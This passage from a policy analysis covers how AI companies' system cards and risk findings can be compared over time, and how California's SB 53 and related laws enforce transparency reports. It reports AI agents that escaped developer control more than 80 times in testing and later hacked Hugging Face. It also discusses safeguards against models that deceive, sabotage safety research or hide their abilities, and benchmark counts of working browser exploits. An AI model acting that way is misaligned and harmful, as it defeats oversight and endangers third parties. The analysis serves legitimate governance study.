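Anthropic replaced its weapons thresholds between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which would normally break the series. But according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of the 4.7 card on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic also compared the two models directly and found no substantial difference on its main risks. An assessor can use that comparison to partly connect the two models' results, but not to convert the old ratings into new ones. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic concluded only that it was no more capable than Mythos Preview, by then Anthropic's most capable model. This sets an upper limit on Opus 4.8's abilities but doesn't show whether they exceeded Opus 4.7's.

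The thresholds changed again before Opus 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists new thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. An assessor therefore needs to adjust the CB-2 finding for Opus 5 before comparing it with earlier results.

Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5 also shows that a developer's findings can differ from what test scores suggest. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Claude Mythos 5 on automated biological tests, yet Anthropic judged it less capable of developing novel weapons. Part of the evidence was a trial in which each model had to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early snapshot of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another. Three runs are limited evidence, but they measured sustained work that the shorter tests don't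 capture.

The findings for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are comparable because they have the same wording and fall under the same version of the scaling policy, but Anthropic responded to them differently. It gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as Opus 4.8, and gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had built for Fable 5. The separate column for responses records this change without implying that Opus 5.5 had crossed a new threshold.

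Plotting the alignment ratings as four of "very low" followed by one of "low" would hide an earlier increase. Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 described the risk as "very low but not negligible". *Claude Opus 4.8*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that the risk for Opus 4.8 was unchanged from Opus 4.7 but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 was one of those earlier models, so Anthropic's estimate rose between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, even though both were "very low". An entry for this increase would still need adjustment because the sabotage report and the later cards may not define the risk in quite the same way.

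The plot would also misplace the later increase. Anthropic first used "low" in a system card on 1 September, for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, three weeks before Opus 5.5 came out. The August Risk Report behind the change covers Anthropic's models as a group. Opus 5 was already on sale when the report appeared, so the July rating of "very low" is probably out of date. Economists keep every dated edition, or "vintage", of a statistic that is revised. An assessor can likewise store both the rating at release and any later revision.

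The series on automated research breaks at Opus 5 because Anthropic had revised its threshold and its earlier tests could no longer rule out dangerous ability. Opus 5 beat the top human level on all but two of those tests. Anthropic now relies mainly on its staff's experience of using the model, supported by the capability index and internal measures of research speed. It gave the same two grounds for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5: the model could not replace its researchers, and AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The findings for the two models are comparable, although outsiders can't repeat the assessment.

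The last column lists different evaluators for Opus 5 and 5.5, but that isn't evidence that scrutiny rose or fell. The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 on simulated computer networks and on alignment. METR (2026) had API access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to examine whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR did the work unpaid. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

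Anthropic wrote in the Opus 5.5 card that external testing was consistent with its finding on AI research. METR stated that it hadn't set out to verify compliance with any threshold. An assessor should record both statements, because readers could take Anthropic's alone as outside confirmation that Opus 5.5 was below the threshold.

Together, the entries are good evidence that Opus models became more capable between April and September, but much weaker evidence about whether they became more dangerous. A model could move from far below CB-2 to just below it without any change in its entry. Anthropic also justified most of the findings by comparing an Opus model with a stronger one from outside the lineage, so those findings can't be assessed from the Opus entries alone.

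### Fable 5 and the choice of series

Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's leading model when it came out in February. Two months later, in the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its "previous frontier model". Anthropic kept releasing Opus models, but they were now its second tier. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one stronger model, came out in June, between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

An assessor can either follow the Opus lineage or track Anthropic's strongest released model at each date. The two series start together and then separate:

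| Date in 2026 | Latest Opus model | Strongest released model |
|---|---|---|
| End of February | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
| End of April | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
| End of May | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
| End of June | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| End of July | Opus 5 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in Anthropic's judgement |
| Early September | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| End of September | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.1, depending on the test |

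The choice can change the apparent date of a jump in ability. On ExploitBench, a model tries to build working attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. With five trials under each of two conditions, every model gets 410 attempts. Anthropic reports these totals for complete attacks:

| Model | Release | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | May | 2 |
| Mythos 5 | June | 132 |
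| Opus 5 | July | 99 |

In the Opus series, the number of attacks rises from 2 to 99 in July, but Anthropic had already released a model capable of 132 in June. An assessor relying on the Opus series for warning would have noticed the change a month late. They might also have credited Opus 5 with a breakthrough, when it was partly catching up with a stronger model.

The strongest model also tends to get the most thorough tests. Anthropic may leave out trials with people for models that don't advance the frontier, as it did for Opus 5, but its card for Mythos 5.1 has a section on chemical and biological tests run by people. METR tested both Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in connection with AI research, so a series of the strongest models might also allow a comparison of outside evaluations over time that the Opus lineage does not.

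However, an assessor would have to define "strongest". In July, Opus 5 had the highest point estimate on Anthropic's capability index, at 162.1, compared with 161.3 for Mythos 5. The difference was well within the margin of error, and Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* reports that Opus 5 equalled or beat Fable 5 on most coding and office-work benchmarks. An assessor who picked the highest score would therefore choose a different model from one who followed Anthropic's judgement.

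If an assessor selects the strongest model by the same score the series tracks, the series can never fall, because a new model that scores lower won't replace the old one. Chance also pushes the series upwards, since a lucky result is more likely to be the highest. It is better to choose the strongest model by one measure, such as a broad index, and track its results on other measures.

An assessor also needs to define "released". Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, so the strongest model available to ordinary customers in May was still an Opus model. Fable 5 brought the stronger tier to general users, with more safeguards than Mythos 5. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, one of those safeguards can pass a request about developing advanced language models to an Opus model. A test of Fable 5 with this safeguard on might partly measure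 Opus, so the Mythos version is better for tracking underlying ability.

Neither series includes unreleased models. On 14 August, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic disclosed the model in its August Risk Report, not in a release report. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic published much of the August report's content without being required to. An assessor can mark the date of such a disclosure beside the series, but shouldn't add the model as a release.

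Tracking the strongest model is better for judging where AI development is heading or comparing companies' progress, because product names don't mean the same thing across companies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol shares a name with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the GPT-6 Astra card mainly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. A series that followed the Sol name would miss Astra. Each developer still needs its own series, because developers use different thresholds and tests.

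The lineage is more useful for finding out what happens when customers move from one version to the next, and for detecting setbacks such as Opus 5's worse forecasting score. An assessor can build both series from the same dataset if each row identifies the model, its parent, its release date and who could use it.

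## What keeps the record complete and consistent, and what would improve it?

SB 53 gives California some power to punish false or missing transparency reports, but it does much less to preserve old reports or keep new ones in a consistent format.

### False statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their own frameworks. Neither prohibition applies to statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable under the circumstances.

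The exception covers a statement only if it was both honest and reasonable. If a developer sincerely trusted a badly designed test, a court might find its statement honest but unreasonable. The exception would probably protect a developer that tested carefully and turned out to be wrong. Section 22757.12 does not expressly require that developer to correct its report later, so an outdated finding may stay online with no sign that the developer has changed its mind.

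The bans also cover less of a system card than a reader might expect. A claim that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon is plainly about catastrophic risk, but an inflated coding benchmark score probably isn't, unless the developer uses it as evidence about such a risk. Other laws against deceptive business practices may apply to the score. SB 53 itself does little to protect the accuracy of benchmark scores like this one, which are the easiest numbers to plot over time.

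A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a compliant document, makes a banned statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish reports too, but the penalty section doesn't mention them. An assessor should therefore be more cautious about treating a smaller company's lack of reports as evidence that it released nothing.

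A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that has just passed $500 million, and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The total could be larger, because the statute doesn't define what counts as one violation. A report that lacks three of the required summaries might count as one violation or three. The section provides only for monetary penalties and doesn't mention a court order to publish the missing report.

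Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A researcher who notices a missing report can complain to the state but can't sue the developer under this section.

Employees may be better placed than outsiders to notice that a developer has left something out. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General that the company has broken the law and have reasonable cause to believe it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Contractors and former employees lack the same protection, and a panel advising the governor recommended in November 2026 that the state extend it to them, according to CalMatters.

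### Redactions and old reports

Developers may redact a report to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute gives the public no right to see it later.

Five years is a short time to keep redacted text for a record that tracks models over time. Anthropic released five Opus models between February and September 2026. Even if it released only five a year, it would have released about 25 more by the time it could delete the text it had redacted from the first report.

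The five-year rule also doesn't apply to anything the developer published in full:

| Information | Who holds it | Can the public read it? | Required period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Developer, on its website | Yes | None stated |
| Frontier AI frameworks | Developer, on its website | Yes | None stated |
| Text redacted from either | Developer | No | Five years |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | No | None stated |
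| Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Only anonymised, combined information, from 2027 | None stated |

SB 53 does not create a state archive of transparency reports or require developers to keep old reports online, number versions or list edits. If a developer took down a report a month after release, the Attorney General could argue that the company was no longer publishing it "clearly and conspicuously". The developer could reply that it had met the section's only deadline, the day of deployment.

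California will produce three annual reports under the law from January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will cover incidents, the Attorney General will cover reports from employees, and the Department of Technology will review the law's definitions. None of these reports has to list the transparency reports that developers published that year, so no state body has to check whether any are missing.

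### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 10 February 2026, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards required by its own Preparedness Framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so breaking a commitment could also violate state law.

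The Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards designed to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, which are separate from the cybersecurity safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), the framework bars OpenAI from releasing a model rated "high" for cybersecurity until it has put safeguards in place, such as limiting some abilities to trusted users. OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it treated the model as High and activated the associated safeguards.

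The two sides disagreed about when the framework required this separate set. The Midas Project read the requirement as applying to any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI said it applied only when that capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The readings differ only for models that are High on cybersecurity but lack this autonomy, which is how OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex.

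OpenAI told Nolan that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it used the system card to clarify what it meant. It based its finding about autonomy on proxy tests, which measure related abilities, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

The Midas Project also argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company couldn't be sure that the new one lacked that ability. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

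OpenAI's position is weakest on how it treated uncertainty. As a precaution, it rated the model High for cybersecurity without definitive evidence, but it didn't do the same for autonomy, where it also lacked a definitive test. That doesn't prove a violation, and the Attorney General would have trouble proving one if the wording really was ambiguous.

The good-faith exception might not excuse a failure to comply with a framework either. It covers false or misleading statements, while the duty to comply is in a different subdivision that has no such exception. Good faith could still affect how severe a court considered the violation.

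The main difficulty for an assessor is that OpenAI explained the rule and reported the result in the same document. Anyone who had archived only the framework would not have known how the company was interpreting the rule. If the explanation materially modified the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified version and a justification within 30 days. OpenAI did not have to publish either if the explanation only clarified existing wording. A developer can therefore change how readers understand a threshold without publishing a new version of the framework.

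The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By late November, no official finding or penalty over the release had been made public. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it until it changes the plan.

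### The state's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was preparing for more enforcement before SB 53 took effect. In November 2025, Cease, Weaver and colleagues reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". But the state's largest enforcement action so far relies on older laws.

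On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, not SB 53. The choice may reflect the remedies Bonta is seeking, which, as the title indicates, include both money and orders that would change OpenAI's conduct.

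Some of the allegations still involve duties similar to those in SB 53. Bonta claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. A ruling on those claims could indicate how California courts judge a developer's safety statements, even if it didn't interpret SB 53.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the California attorney general's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

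The case also shows how much information the release reports can omit. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Transparency reports cover only deployed models, so they need not include a count of such events. Many may not have been reportable as critical safety incidents either, because a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. However, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can qualify without injury if the risk of catastrophe materially increases.

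Even a state investigator may struggle to fill the gaps. Attorney General Bonta served an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes his claim that OpenAI had responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The court has not yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, an assessor without subpoena power who asks a company for a missing test setting is unlikely to get much.

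### Flexible reports or a common core?

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of how to implement the law, makes the best case for letting developers choose their own tests and layout. It argues that a premature rule could entrench a bad policy, so companies should design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies should check their claims.

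The history of SWE-bench Verified supports this argument. A template written when Newsom signed SB 53 could easily have required that benchmark. The state would then have had to amend the template twice within a year, once when OpenAI abandoned the benchmark and again when it withdrew its recommended replacement. Until each amendment, developers would have kept publishing scores that no longer meant much.

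The main argument for standardised reporting comes from the Legislature, which based its call on a finding that not all developers were providing reports that were "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. Without a common core of content, a company that publishes a worrying result in detail can look more dangerous than one that reports only a reassuring conclusion. Even numerical results may be impossible to compare if the test settings are missing, as they were for most of the results that Reuel and colleagues collected.

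According to La Nación's *Respaldada por Anthropic*, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but wanted later rules to require more information about safety tests. Companies can provide more detail in their own formats, so Anthropic's position doesn't imply support for a fixed template.

The need for flexibility is a strong argument against requiring a fixed list of tests, since benchmarks become less useful over time. It is a much weaker argument against requiring a fixed list of facts about each test, because readers will always need to know which snapshot the developer tested, whether its safeguards were on and how many attempts it had. A common core of requirements could cover those facts and leave the choice of tests to the developer.

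Even this version has drawbacks. Companies might treat the minimum as all they need to publish, and readers might use identical tables to compare developers whose thresholds mean different things. The state would also need new authority, because SB 53 doesn't authorise an agency to write a template. Developers could voluntarily agree on a template, which might then become one of the industry best practices that the law encourages, but the Attorney General couldn't enforce it.

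*Trust but Verify* treats the right level of detail in safety frameworks as one of the main choices California has to make. Looking beyond SB 53, its summary recommends that the state:

- strengthen the organisations and methods available for evaluating AI;
- make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents;
- respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

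Better evaluators would improve the findings in future reports, but these priorities don't include a common format for them. Since finishing work on the study, one writer has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another has moved to Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### A minimum table and retests of the previous model

A useful minimum table would put the new model beside the previous one and show the conditions for each score. In this invented example, a developer has made its test easier by allowing four attempts at each task instead of one:

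| Field | Previous model, original report | Previous model, retested | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | A-3 | A-3 | B-7 |
| Test version | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | Off | Off | Off |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Score | 40% | 52% | 60% |

Without the middle column, a reader would see only a 20-point rise. Based on the retest, 12 of those points come from the extra attempts and 8 from the new model. The table would also need the framework version, the risk finding and the name of any outside evaluator, but it could still fit on one page per risk.

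Retesting is the most informative remedy and also the most expensive. A score probably doesn't need retesting if the developer can show that nothing about the test has changed. Trials with human participants cost too much to repeat for every release, so a rule could exempt them and require the developer to mark the break in the record instead.

If developers retest only the previous model each time, small errors build up over successive comparisons. Suppose each comparison between neighbouring models has an independent random error of about 2 points. Adding up the nine comparisons from the first model to the tenth gives a typical error of √9 × 2, or 6 points. Comparing the first and tenth models directly would have an error of only about 2 points. Developers could therefore retest the previous model each time and an older one perhaps once a year.

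### Lists of changes and a public archive

A list of changes would take much less work. It should have one part for edits to the report since publication and another for changes in tests, definitions and evaluators since the previous model's report. The second part matters more for comparing models over time. A few lines would be enough, such as "the biology questions are the same, but the model now has internet access".

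Lists written by developers are often incomplete, as Zhu found for safety frameworks, but requiring a developer to write "no changes" when there are none would still help. If a developer wrote this after replacing a test for biological weapons, the Attorney General could argue that it had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. That argument would be harder to make if the developer had simply not mentioned the change.

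A public archive would let readers check those lists against the full text. Developers would submit each report on the day they publish it, and every edited version afterwards. The archive would give each file a number and a timestamp, which would settle disputes such as whether Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 23 or 24 July. If developers also had to submit their frameworks, the archive would preserve the rules behind old findings.

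The archive should come first, because every other remedy depends on having the old documents. It would also be cheap, since even 100 reports a year at 20 megabytes each would take up only 2 gigabytes. An archive wouldn't make developers' statements more accurate or their tests more alike, and it couldn't recover texts that nobody saved. A university or non-profit could start one now from public files, but only a legal duty to submit reports would guarantee that it received every edition.

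### California's newer laws and proposals

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a state register of AI auditors and a voluntary higher tier of government-approved "independent verification organizations". CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the bills as an attempt to stop companies from being the only judges of their own technology.

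According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, registered auditors must keep their audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. That is twice as long as developers must keep redacted text under SB 53. Each audit report must also state its scope, objectives and results. Many descriptions of outside testing omit much of this information. Registration numbers would let assessors reliably identify the same auditor in different reports.

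But neither law requires a developer to have an audit, so the new records could have large gaps. The rules apply to audits of the controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law, so they may not cover an outside group that only tests a model's hacking ability.

The state standards that the governor's panel recommended in November would go further. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into testing procedures, assess models continually and give regulators their unredacted findings. If the procedures stayed the same from one model to the next, regulators would have something close to a time series of comparable results. The public would benefit only if the state also published results.

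The panel also suggested that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire them. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so they can keep working with them. State assignment might also make the series more consistent if the same auditor tested successive models. Another proposal would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which transparency reports don't have to include today.

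Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, wants Newsom to act before then by calling a special session or using his existing powers.

### New York, Illinois, Europe and the annual review

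*Trust but Verify* describes the newer laws, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. Developers may therefore be able to satisfy all three states with the same system card. The newer laws let more states enforce the duty to publish, but a reused card adds no new measurements to the record. If one state later required more detail about tests, developers would probably put it in the shared card, and readers in California would benefit too.

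New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to register. A register would help an assessor identify which companies should be publishing reports, but it wouldn't show which of their models or updates need one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what a time series needs. Developers that have signed the code must include a version number, the date and a changelog explaining how and why the report changed when they update a model report. But the reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and the code requires developers to publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office may therefore hold a more orderly record than the public does. OpenAI treats its European and Californian reports as equivalent, so its readers could benefit from the European rules if it also publishes the version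 history.

California's annual review of definitions could affect which models are in the series. By 1 January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It has to consider federal and international thresholds and look for definitions that are simpler to apply. The statute doesn't require the review to cover the definition of "substantially modified" or the eleven items in a transparency report.

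A new threshold could make the record inconsistent over time even if no developer changed its tests. If the Legislature raised the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 would no longer need a report. Its developer might keep publishing system cards voluntarily, but an assessor could no longer treat a missing card as a possible violation. The state could reduce the inconsistency by requiring reports under both definitions for a year, just as statisticians run an old and a new survey in parallel.

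### The risk of federal preemption

SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. Congress rejected one proposed ban on state AI laws in July 2025, and the California Attorney General urged Congress to abandon another later that year. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at a uniform national policy on AI.

In February, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described Trump's executive order as a threat to SB 53. Senator Wiener objected to the federal government telling states not to regulate AI while failing to regulate it itself, and argued that his law would make a good national standard. No federal statute is known to have displaced SB 53 by late November 2026, and developers were still publishing system cards.

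If Congress overrode part of SB 53, the rest might survive, because the law allows valid provisions to stand without invalid ones. Without the duty to publish transparency reports, future reports would be voluntary again. If only the penalties were removed, developers would still have to publish, but the duty would be hard to enforce. A federal law that required its own reports could continue the record, but only if it used similar definitions or developers reported under both systems for a time.

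SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents in place of the state requirement, if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. This provision doesn't cover transparency reports, so a developer can't currently replace its California report with a federal one.
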